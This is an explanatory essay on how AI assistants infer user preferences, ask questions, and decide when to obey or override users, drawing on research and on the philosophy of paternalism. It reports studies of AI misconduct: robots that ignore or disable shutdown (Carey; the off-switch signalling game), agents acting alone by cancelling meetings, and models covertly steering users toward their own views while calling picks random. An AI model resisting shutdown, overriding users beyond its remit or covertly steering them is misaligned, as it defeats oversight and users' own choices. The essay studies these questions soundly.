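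Patel and colleagues also trained a model to ask, using a method called Reflection-DPO. A "student" model attempts the task without access to the user's preferences, and a "teacher" model that has them generates the action it would have taken at each step. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, the student is given that action and writes a question that might have helped, perhaps about toppings. The researchers keep the question as a training example if it makes the student more likely to choose the teacher's action. Otherwise they use the teacher's action, provided the student doesn't assign it too low a probability. Training then makes the student favour these examples over its original actions.

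The questions were essential. A student trained only on the teacher's actions satisfied about 17% of preferences, compared with about 28% for an untrained model that wasn't allowed to ask anything. Because the teacher already knew the answers, the student learned to act without asking.

The table compares these methods with REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran on the same benchmark with the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. "Seen" users were those available for training or as examples.

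| Method | Preferences satisfied, seen users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
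| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO asked four or five more questions than there were relevant preferences, because its training didn't penalise questions. The model that asked before every action wasted some questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. Without examples of other users, REVOIR asked about two questions and did almost as well as that model, so it must have been better at choosing its questions, guessing preferences or using the answers. Adding the examples raised REVOIR's score by about seven points, which put it ahead of that model. The examples presumably help most with people who resemble those users, and the average score doesn't show how the least typical users fared.

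All of these users were simulated. When nine people reviewed some of the question-answering conversations, they were satisfied with 10 of 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Real users may therefore tolerate more and correct less than the simulated users in REVOIR.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a real preference for long flights and an employer's rule are equally likely to explain the user's past choices, and there is a 60% chance that the next trip is for work. A short flight is right only if the rule explains those choices and the next trip is a holiday, which has a 20% chance. Learning either fact alone gives the assistant no reason to switch from the long flight, so each question is worth nothing by itself. Learning both is worth 0.2, because the assistant can then choose the short flight when it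 is right.

Pranav M R and colleagues removed details from long descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by rewarding it for doing so through questions to a simulated user. Then 76 people tried to recreate pictures by describing them and answering the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, participants answered 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90, and the results were closer to the original. The questions averaged about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so counting questions alone would overstate the saving, but each round still took 440 seconds instead of 534. The participants could see the picture throughout, whereas a traveller may not have decided what they want.

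### Wording the question

People in different situations answer a good question differently. If the assistant suspects a slip, it can write, "One flight takes seven hours and the other eleven, both for $400. Which should I book?" A traveller who tapped the wrong line or never looked at the durations will now choose the short flight. Naming the feature in doubt, as Merker and colleagues' robot did, draws the person's attention to it.

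A traveller who chooses a longer flight may have a lasting preference, or may be following an employer's rule or visiting a friend. The assistant can ask, "Should I look for longer flights on other trips too, or only on some?" The traveller can answer without giving a reason, which may be private, such as a medical condition that makes short connections difficult.

"Most people prefer the seven-hour flight. Are you sure you want the longer one?" is a worse question because it invites the traveller to give way. Suppose that 40% of people who like long flights would agree to switch, and so would everyone who doesn't like them. If the traveller agrees after two long flights, there is still a 63% chance that they like long flights. An assistant that treats the reply as an answer to a neutral question puts the chance at 32% and books short flights from then on, confirming its prior with evidence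 that its own question produced.

Asking questions does not in itself seem to push people towards a norm. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared the later judgements of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written down their preferences, and found no shift. However, GPT-4 was instructed to ask informative questions, not to defend the usual choice.

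### Open questions, choices and undo

The same study compared three kinds of question. GPT-4 asked people open questions or yes-or-no questions, or invented specific cases for them to judge. It spent up to five minutes finding out which articles they wanted to read, when they thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. A model then predicted each person's decisions on new cases. Across all the methods compared, 388 people took part.

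No format was best in every setting. Open questions did particularly well for articles, where tastes are broad. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own written descriptions in every setting, though the difference was not significant for the moral question. For email addresses, only the invented cases were significantly better than asking nothing. A specific case can reveal more than a stated rule. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People generally found invented cases and yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a description.

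For an atypical user, the main drawback of a fixed choice is that the assistant writes the options. A traveller who picks between two flights can't mention a sister near the connecting airport unless the assistant leaves space for a comment. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of questioning could help people with rare preferences, though they didn't test it on them separately. Open questions take more effort to answer, but they don't have to be burdensome. Participants in Peng and colleagues' study found it much less frustrating to state a preference in their own words than to pick the relevant features from a list. A reasonable compromise is to offer two or three options and let the user write something else.

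The assistant can also act and make the action easy to undo. Suppose changing a flight counts as a loss of 0.3 for the traveller. After two long flights, the assistant would be wrong 19% of the time, so booking a long flight and offering to change it has an average loss of 0.057, less than the 0.1 for asking a question. But if the traveller misses half of the errors and each of those counts as the full loss of 1, the average rises to 0.12 and asking becomes the better choice. A message such as "I booked the eleven-hour flight, as on your last two trips. You can change it free until tomorrow" helps only if the traveller reads it in time.

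Some users would rather be asked than have the assistant guess. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark about how users want assistants to interact with them, an assistant fills in a missing time for a calendar entry and tells the user it did so. The user objects that it should have asked. Other users in the same benchmark complain that the assistant says too much. How much a user minds being asked is therefore a preference in its own right, and the assistant can learn it from how the user responds.

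### Who has to answer, and how often

The value-of-information rule directs most questions to atypical users. In the earlier example of the traveller's first booking, with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the assistant has no reason to question anyone who picks a short flight, because that choice confirms the prior. It questions only those who pick a long flight, as 90% of people who like long flights do, along with 10% of everyone else. Each question is justified for its own booking, but a person with several unusual preferences could face such questions about flights, meals and email style in each new app, while other people hardly notice the assistant asking anything. Offering to undo the action has the same problem, since only the people the assistant gets wrong have to undo anything.

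Telling an assistant to ask more questions also leads it to ask more needless ones. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate a phone, agents given a separate step for clarifying the request asked more of the questions they needed to ask, but also more that they didn't. Giving them more of the user's history reduced needless questions but didn't help them notice what was still unresolved.

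The best remedy is to remember the answer, which also makes asking more worthwhile because one answer can improve many later tasks. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seat preference, where asking carries a penalty of 0.15 and the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An assistant that considers one booking at a time will never ask, but over four bookings the answer is worth 0.20. By the same reasoning, a question with a penalty of 0.1 is worth asking if the answer will improve five of the traveller's bookings by 0.025 each, for a total of 0.125.

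Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated users with 20 tasks each. About a third of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the assistant could reuse the answers in later tasks. An assistant that judged questions only by their value to the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences, while one that also counted future tasks learned 80.3%. Asking about every unknown preference was worse than never asking. Their measure of a question's burden includes the risk of disclosing personal information as well as the effort of answering, and their assistant doesn't repeat a question that the user has refused to answer.

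An assistant that remembers a user's answer can avoid repeating the question only if it also records when the answer applies. Liang and colleagues describe a user, Kate, who says her favourite drink is Coke. The assistant brings her one when she is sleepy and learns that she prefers tea then. Later it relies on that memory and brings her tea, but by then she has switched to coffee. For the traveller, a note such as "wants longer flights on work trips, asked in March" gives the assistant a reason to ask again before a holiday but not before the next conference.

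## When the assistant should act on its own expectation instead

Even a direct instruction can differ from what a person wants. A traveller who tells the assistant to book the eleven-hour flight may have misread the list, and may be asleep when the assistant tries to check. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes the formal case for sometimes disobeying.

In the setting Milli and colleagues study, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both aim to maximize the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about it from the orders, which are sometimes mistaken. They define the robot's autonomy advantage as its expected extra reward over a robot that follows every order.

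"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best robot's advantage over one that follows every order is never negative. The best robot acts on the averaged reward function that Ramachandran and Amir described. Following every order is one of the policies open to it, so its best policy can't be worse. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake.

Of the 1,000 travellers, 50 like long flights. If 10% of the travellers order the wrong flight, an obedient assistant books the right one for 900 of them. Even a traveller who orders a long flight has only a 32% chance of liking it, so an assistant with the correct prior books everyone a short flight and is right for 950.

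All 50 of the assistant's errors fall on the people who like long flights. The obedient assistant would have booked long flights for 45 of them. The theorem guarantees a gain on average across users, but not for each user. The assistant books correctly for 81% of this group at the second order, 73% at the third and 95% at the fourth, which is the first time it does better than the 90% they would get from obedience.

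The advantage can also come from the user's own past orders. If the traveller has ordered three long flights and then orders a short one, there is still an 81% chance that they like long flights, so the best assistant would disobey and choose a long flight, even though that preference is unusual. If half of all travellers liked long flights, the assistant would follow every first order and gain only later, by catching orders that didn't fit the earlier ones. The theorem therefore supports correcting mistakes, whether or not the correction matches what most people want.

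### When the assistant's model is wrong

The guarantee assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when it is wrong. Their robot ignored the prior and acted on whichever reward function made the person's orders most probable. When its model lacked features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than an obedient robot. When the model had extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model but still did better than the obedient robot.

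A likely reason is that a robot with more features has more ways to make sense of an order, while one with too few treats the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few. The drawback, which Bobu and colleagues found with their robot arm, is that a wrong explanation can fit the behaviour by chance.

Ignoring the prior has advantages for an atypical user. Milli and colleagues proved that the robot in their simulations that ignores the prior follows a person's first order whenever some reward function in its model would make that order the best choice. A robot that uses a prior might not. Wrong assumptions about how error-prone the person is can also mislead a robot that uses a prior, but they don't affect the actions of the robot that ignores it. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should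 err on the side of obedience for now.

They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each, works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. With a good model, its choice should nearly always match the person's. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

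*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this check would miss. Suppose a robot can't distinguish two actions, one good and one bad. It predicts the person's orders perfectly during the trial period, then takes the bad action every time. An assistant that records both of the traveller's flights as "morning, one stop, $400" would pass the check in the same way.

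Carey's main example is a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of the cases with the error, the robot ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. The average loss across all cases is 2.5, in a game where the most anyone can gain is 2. If the robot had a separate rule to shut down whenever told to, the person would gain 0.9 on average. For a booking assistant, the equivalent is a cancel button that works regardless of what the assistant has inferred about the traveller.

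### How false certainty becomes a reason to override

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine why a robot would let a person stop it at all. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The action is worth U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs allows the action only when it does them good, so

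value of acting at once = E[U]

value of letting the person decide = E[max(U, 0)]

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The second value is never lower than the first, and it is higher whenever the robot thinks the action might do harm. The person's decision is useful because it carries information the robot lacks. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the decision, and should leave it to the person only if the person never errs.

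Suppose the assistant is about to book a short flight, worth 1 to a traveller who wants it and −1 to one who doesn't. The traveller can stop the booking but makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If the assistant puts the chance that the traveller likes long flights at 32%, booking at once is worth 0.36 and letting the traveller decide is worth 0.58. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, the values are 0.998 and 0.899, so it should book. With these payoffs, the assistant should leave the decision to the traveller whenever the assistant is more likely to be wrong than the traveller is.

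But the assistant has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and language models tend to underestimate how much people differ. If 5% of people like long flights but the assistant's prior is 0.1%, it will conclude that a single choice of a long flight is 99% likely to be a slip, when the correct figure is 68%. The assistant can't tell from the calculation that its certainty is unjustified. The more firmly it holds a wrong prior, the more the user's objections will look to it like mistakes it should correct.

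Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot ineffective, so an assistant should not doubt everything. But it needs some uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if people sometimes make mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

### When the prior deserves weight

The assistant should rely most on general expectations when it has little evidence about the user, such as a single choice of a long flight, or when the evidence is ambiguous, such as when the long flight was also cheaper.

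A likely slip is another good reason for the assistant to rely on its own expectation, provided there is some sign of one besides the unusual choice itself. For example, the traveller may have tapped within a second of the list loading, or chosen against their own long record. The assistant should also consider how well the person can make the decision at hand, though an unusual taste is not evidence that they make it badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't offer a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone, but that this argument doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

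When a request would harm other people, the user's wishes are not enough to justify helping, because a user's reward function covers only what that user wants. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a bot asked to send phishing emails. More evidence that the user wants to send them would not give the bot a reason to help.

Harm to the user is harder to judge. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses the guide dog as a model, because trainers teach it to refuse an order to cross when a car is coming. The handler wants to cross safely but doesn't know about the car, so the dog serves the handler's own aim by acting on a fact the handler lacks. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) presents a mathematical model that also assumes the follower knows more about the hazards than the person it guides.

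Another of Mirsky's examples is less convincing. A grammar checker corrects a "critical error" in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The user may have dismissed it because the odd wording is deliberate, and the checker, unlike the dog, may have no information that the user lacks.

### A case with unequal losses

The risk of a severe or irreversible outcome can justify acting on the prior even when the user's unusual preference is probably real. Suppose the traveller's phone is full, and the assistant must either delete the old photographs or move them to an archive. As with the flights, 5% of people want them gone and choose deletion 90% of the time, while everybody else chooses it 10% of the time. Archiving unwanted photographs is a loss of 1, because the traveller has to delete them later. Deleting photographs that the traveller wanted to keep is a loss of 50.

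| Past deletions in a row | Chance the traveller wants them deleted | Expected loss from deleting | Expected loss from archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 33.9 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 81% | 9.5 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 1.3 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Deleting the photographs is better only when the chance that the traveller wants them deleted exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. So after two past choices, the assistant should book the long flight but keep the photographs, even though it is equally sure of both preferences.

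A designer who assumes a larger loss can justify overriding a user for only slightly longer. If the traveller's past choices are independent, raising the loss from 50 to 5,000 means the assistant starts deleting after six of them instead of four. An assistant that still archives after twenty deletions is no longer weighing evidence about this traveller.

### Between deferring and overriding

Archiving the photographs is a mild form of overriding, because the traveller can still delete them. Other responses also avoid an either-or choice between the user's behaviour and the assistant's expectation.

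The assistant can follow the choice the user has shown and mention its concern once. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) provides an argument for this. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system the computer runs. The assistant knows which version the deletion program is for. Running the program for the newer version on the older system crashes the computer, a loss of 5, while the opposite mismatch is a loss of 1.

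If the assistant says nothing about the program and always waits for the person's decision, the average result is 1. If it runs the less dangerous program without asking and waits only with the other, the average rises to 1.75. If it tells the person which program it has and then waits, the average is 2, because the person can choose to run the program only when it fits. Garber and colleagues proved that when an assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always leaving the decision to the person is optimal. The proof assumes that the person never errs and that messages take no effort to read.

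The assistant might mention to the traveller that the seven-hour flight costs the same. Once the traveller has read this, repeating it at the next booking adds no information.

The assistant has to raise its concern before any step that the user can't reverse. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents that could act while it was unclear which record the user meant. When the action was an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other matching record in its final message in 63% of the runs where it acted, but by then it had already cancelled one.

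*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those it can undo exactly, those it can only partly make up for, and those it can't make up for at all. A better language model doesn't change which group an action belongs to, so designers have to change the tools, for example by adding a way to undo a step, or put irreversible steps last.

Preparing for both possibilities is sometimes better than guessing. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues had people use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards a bite of food. A standard system, which waits until it can predict which bite the person wants, helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to start. Their system turned the fork and moved towards all the bites at once. With this system,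 people finished faster and used the joystick less. They also preferred it, though in a simpler grasping task they had no clear preference.

This works only while the same action serves several goals. When the robot's hand was directly between two objects, no movement brought it closer to both. An assistant can fill in the passenger's details for both flights, or hold both fares if the airlines allow it, but eventually it has to buy one.

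When nobody is available to answer, the assistant can also wait. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings and volunteered people for presentations in a research group. An early version learned from examples when to ask its user, and acted alone if it got no reply within five minutes. One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting after getting no reply for five minutes. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

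The replacement planned a sequence of steps, such as asking, postponing the meeting once, and deciding alone only if there was still no answer. It weighed how good each party's decision would probably be, how soon the user might reply, and how much trouble the delay would cause everyone else. Scerri and colleagues report that it made sensible decisions over several months of continuous use. The user's silence alone was a poor reason to act on a guess, because the assistant had no more information after five minutes than before.

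### Open and covert overriding

If the assistant overrides the traveller's preference, it can do so openly: "I booked the seven-hour flight because the longer one lands after your meeting starts. You can switch until midnight." The traveller can then correct a wrong assumption about the meeting. The assistant could also override the preference covertly by leaving the eleven-hour flight off the list, and the traveller wouldn't know to object.

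In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) call a model's influence covert if a user who believed the model's statements would think its answer was unbiased. In one of their experiments, a user can't decide between two leisure activities and asks the model to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had rated higher in a separate conversation, and mostly presented the pick as random.

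An assistant can also appear to defer to a user by following a minor preference, such as one for short answers, while making a larger decision for them. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. When a model's memory recorded that the user liked short answers, Gemini named one option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers and DeepSeek did so in 33%, compared with at most 3% when the memory was neutral.

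In *Advising or Convincing?* (November 2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues measured how far models steer advice towards their own opinions. They gave six models 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI, and first made each model choose a side. In fresh conversations, they then asked the model to argue for a given side, to help a user think through a question someone else had asked the user, or to advise a user facing the decision personally. In the last two cases, they tested users leaning towards each side.

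Two language models scored how strongly each reply supported either side, from −4 to 4. If the model being tested fully backs its own side whichever way the user leans, its own influence is 4 and the user's is 0. If it always fully backs the user's side, its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4.

Every model could argue for either side almost equally well when told to, but they differed when the user wanted help thinking a question through. The first three columns below cover the public policy questions, and the last covers critical replies on all 220.

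| Model | Model's own influence | User's influence | Replies without a verdict | Critical replies that disclose the model's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

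The models pushed their own views least on public policy, and more than four times as hard on moral questions. Across all subjects, they criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when they had chosen the other side, and in 16% when they had chosen the same side. In 85% of critical replies, the models didn't disclose that they had a view.

In one example, users were deciding whether to thank a group by replying to everyone on an email. Claude Sonnet 5, which had chosen the side against replying to all, told a user inclined to do so that this was "worth reconsidering" and told one inclined not to that their instinct was "generally right". Both answers read like neutral help with a decision, but only the user with the less conventional habit had to defend it.

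The 85% figure overstates how much disagreement the models hid. Grok answered "No" outright to users who favoured cancelling student debt, which made its disagreement clear, but the study counts a view as disclosed only if the model presents it as its own. Some questions are also less open than others, such as whether an executive should use a competitor's confidential information or whether to stand in the aisle while the plane is still taxiing. Models may criticise one side more on these questions because the arguments against it are better.

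Better arguments probably don't explain the whole effect. Pradhan and colleagues could examine the internal activity of three models, and found a pattern that distinguished agreement with the user from disagreement. Pushing the activity against the model's own side reversed the advice of Qwen and Ministral but barely changed Muse's. Qwen's average score went from 1.29 in favour of its own side to 1.76 against it. The same push had little effect when the models were arguing for an assigned side. It also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, which the researchers excluded, but a push half as strong left 96% of its replies intact and still moved the advice in the same direction.

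Claude Sonnet 5's record shows that models can disclose their views more often. But among the replies that steered the user, those that disclosed a view favored the model's side at least as strongly as those that didn't.

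## Autonomy, paternalism and whose choice it is

Suppose the assistant has correctly worked out that the traveller likes long flights. The calculations so far would have it book one, because they score a booking by the traveller's own reward function. That standard is an ethical assumption, which evidence about the traveller cannot establish. People sometimes like things they wish they didn't like. Some want little because they have never been able to get more. And a traveller who would have chosen the long flight may still object if the assistant books it without asking.

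Two users illustrate the disagreements. The traveller likes eleven-hour flights because they are a chance to read, and this habit harms nobody. A saver asks the assistant to help put aside $300 a month for a deposit on a flat, then uses up that money by having the assistant order a $30 dinner ten times a month.

### Mill on knowing and choosing

Most of the later debate starts from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may restrict what an adult does only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to compel them. A booking assistant has much less power than a state, but when it overrides a user, it still replaces the user's decision with someone else's idea of what is good for the user.

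One of Mill's arguments is that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and they may misapply even true ones to the individual. A language model's prior about flights is such a presumption, because it is true of most travellers but wrong about this one. Mill makes the same point about custom. "Customs are made for customary circumstances, and customary characters," he writes, so a custom may sum up other people's experience accurately and still not suit an unusual person.

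This argument is weaker where the outsider has better records. The assistant may well predict more accurately than the saver whether the saver will cook tomorrow, but it has no such advantage in judging how much the saver enjoys the dinners or how much the flat matters to them.

Mill's other argument is that people develop judgement only by making choices, and that someone who lets others choose their life for them needs only the ability to imitate. He also thought a person's own way of living is best partly because it is their own. This argument would apply even to an assistant that predicted every choice perfectly, because it could still leave its user with nothing to decide.

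That worry is easy to exaggerate for flight bookings. A traveller who delegates a booking has chosen to spend the time on something else. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that more choice isn't always better, since choosing takes effort and makes people answerable for results they could have left to chance. An assistant can therefore respect the traveller's autonomy without asking about every seat.

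Mill allowed more interference than this summary suggests. A passer-by may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because that person doesn't want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, the passer-by should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. People may even press unwanted advice on someone, provided that person has the final say.

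### Soft and hard paternalism

Joel Feinberg developed the bridge case into a general theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Soft paternalism* permits interfering with a self-harming choice only when the choice is substantially involuntary. If that is unclear, it permits interfering for long enough to find out. Ignorance, pressure and delirium can make a choice involuntary, and Feinberg thought such a choice is hardly the person's own. *Hard paternalism* permits interfering even with an informed and voluntary choice. Feinberg rejected it because he thought adults have sovereignty over their own lives, including the right to choose badly.

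Choices can be more or less voluntary, and Feinberg set a higher standard of voluntariness for those that are more dangerous or harder to reverse. This resembles the rule that an assistant should ask sooner about a non-refundable ticket. But on Feinberg's view, high stakes justify only a more careful check that the choice is voluntary. In the photograph example, the possible loss was a good reason to archive the pictures while the assistant was unsure. Once the traveller understands that deletion is permanent and still asks for it, the size of the loss is no longer a reason against deleting them.

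Neither soft nor hard paternalism gives almost any reason to interfere with the traveller's choice of long flights. A soft paternalist might check once that the traveller saw the durations and knows where each flight lands. Most people would choose differently, but that is not evidence that the traveller's choice was involuntary.

The saver is harder to classify. Each order is informed in one sense, because the saver knows what dinner costs. But someone ordering after a long day may not be thinking about the month's total, so a soft paternalist would have the assistant mention it. If the saver reads the total and orders anyway, only a hard paternalist would block the order.

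Dworkin's earlier article *Paternalism* (1972) helps to explain why the saver's case seems different from the traveller's. Dworkin distinguished people who don't fasten their seat belts because they think the nuisance outweighs the risk from people who think the risk matters more but still don't bother. He argued that the case for interfering is stronger with the second group, because interference helps them act on their own priorities. The traveller resembles the first group. The saver may belong to the second, but ten dinners can't establish that, since a person who had stopped caring about the flat would order the same ones.

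In the 1988 book, Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. A saver who regards the dinners as a weakness wants to stop wanting them, so an assistant that made them slightly harder to order would support the saver's autonomy. If the saver has thought it over and now cares more about the dinners, the assistant should drop the savings plan. The stated goal does not always have higher authority, because people state goals they think they ought to have, and a plan made in January may be less considered than the later choice to order dinner.

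The saver can decide this in advance. Dworkin's article uses the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. The saver could tell the assistant to refuse dinner orders once the month's spending reaches a limit. The refusal would then enforce the saver's own rule. But a savings plan can last for years, much longer than it took to pass the Sirens, so the saver needs a way to cancel the arrangement, perhaps after a day's delay.

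### Helping people by their own lights

Most users never set such rules, and an assistant has to arrange their options somehow. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein illustrate this in *Nudge* (2008) with a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever comes first. The manager has to put something first, so no arrangement is neutral, and the same is true for an assistant that lists flights. Thaler and Sunstein recommend the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves" while leaving every option available.

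Their best example is the pension scheme in Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's *Save More Tomorrow* (2004). Employees agreed to put part of each future pay rise into their pensions, and the participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months. They could leave at any time, but 80% were still in the scheme at the fourth pay rise. An assistant could similarly offer to move $300 into a separate account on payday, before the saver can spend any of it on dinner.

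The same approach doesn't help the traveller if the assistant arranges the options to suit the average person. Putting short flights first would steer the traveller away from the longer ones they like. A traveller who reads the whole list can scroll past the short flights, but one who has delegated the booking never sees a list and gets the default flight.

The phrase "as judged by themselves" also doesn't specify whether the judgement that counts is the one the saver makes in January or the one they make at dinner time. Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003) describes poor decisions as ones people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and full self-control. The helper is supposed to work out what the person would choose without those failings.

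In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this idea treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that removing the shell's errors would reveal the agent's true preferences. They find no psychological basis for assuming that the inner agent exists. Suppose a customer picks cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit does. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer could still feel more like cake on seeing it first. If so, neither choice comes from a mistake in reasoning, and removing mistakes doesn't reveal which one the customer "really" prefers.

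If they are right, the problem affects the methods for inferring preferences as well as the ethics. The noisily rational model treats all variation in someone's choices as noise around a single reward function. Evans and colleagues' program for inferring where a walker wants to eat assumes that the walker has a settled preference underneath the temptation, which some people may not have.

The objection doesn't rule out every correction. An assistant can tell the traveller which airport a flight uses without a theory of an ideal traveller, because the error is about a fact and the traveller can recognise it. Sunstein replied in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (2018) that people often have a clear preference before anyone nudges them, and that a nudge can then work like satellite navigation, which helps drivers reach a destination they have chosen. The comparison fits if the saver learns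 that the dinners have used up the month's savings and answers "I had no idea". If the saver instead answers that both the flat and the dinners matter, there may be no ranking for the assistant to discover, and the saver will have to decide which matters more.

### Wants shaped by deprivation

Another reason to distrust a preference is that hardship may have produced it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when an unconscious process has lowered a person's wants to match what they can get. When someone deliberately learns to be content with less, Elster calls it *character planning* instead.

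Elster's test is that a change in which options are available shouldn't by itself reverse someone's preference between two of them. If the fox prefers to leave the grapes while they are out of reach, but prefers to eat them once they are within reach, the first preference was adaptive. Suppose the traveller had spent years able to afford only slow, cheap routes and said they liked them. The original booking would be a fair test, because the fares were equal and the traveller could now afford the seven-hour flight. The traveller still chose eleven hours, which is evidence against an adaptive preference, though a long habit might take more than one booking to change.

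Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences more narrowly in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), as preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions. She does not think such preferences show a lack of autonomy. A woman who eats last and least in a poor household may value her health and still be making the best available bargain with a husband she depends on. Khader recommends that development workers who suspect an adaptive preference discuss it with the person and help improve the options.

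Neither of our users comes near Khader's threshold on the facts so far. But suppose the saver rents a room without a cooker. The dinners would then reflect the lack of a cooker rather than a lack of self-control, and reminders to cook would be insulting. The assistant can't reduce anyone's poverty, but it could help more by looking for cheaper meals nearby or a room with a kitchen, since people may have stopped looking for such options themselves.

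The idea of adaptive preference is easy to misuse. Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), argues that people can too readily dismiss disabled people's reports that they are content with their lives as adaptations to misfortune. The same reasoning could discredit almost anyone who is content with something unusual, and an assistant whose expectations come from the majority would be especially prone to it. The assistant therefore needs evidence of deprivation apart from the preference itself, since "nobody would want that unless they had no choice" only restates its original expectation.

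### An unwise decision in English law

Doctors, carers and courts face these questions with much more at stake, and in England and Wales the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs how they handle them. Section 1 requires them to presume that a person can make a decision unless someone establishes that they can't. They must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to, and they may not treat anyone as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". If the person does lack capacity, whoever decides for them must act in their best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would do.

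The test of capacity concerns how someone decides. Under sections 2 and 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The assessor must find this more likely than not. The same person may lack capacity to manage an investment but have capacity to choose a holiday.

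The word "merely" means that an unwise decision can still prompt questions. The 2007 Code of Practice to the Act describes two triggers for further investigation: a series of unwise decisions that put the person at significant risk of harm or exploitation, and a single decision that is obviously irrational or out of character. The assessor should then consider whether the person has developed an illness that affects the decision, is under pressure from someone else, or needs more information.

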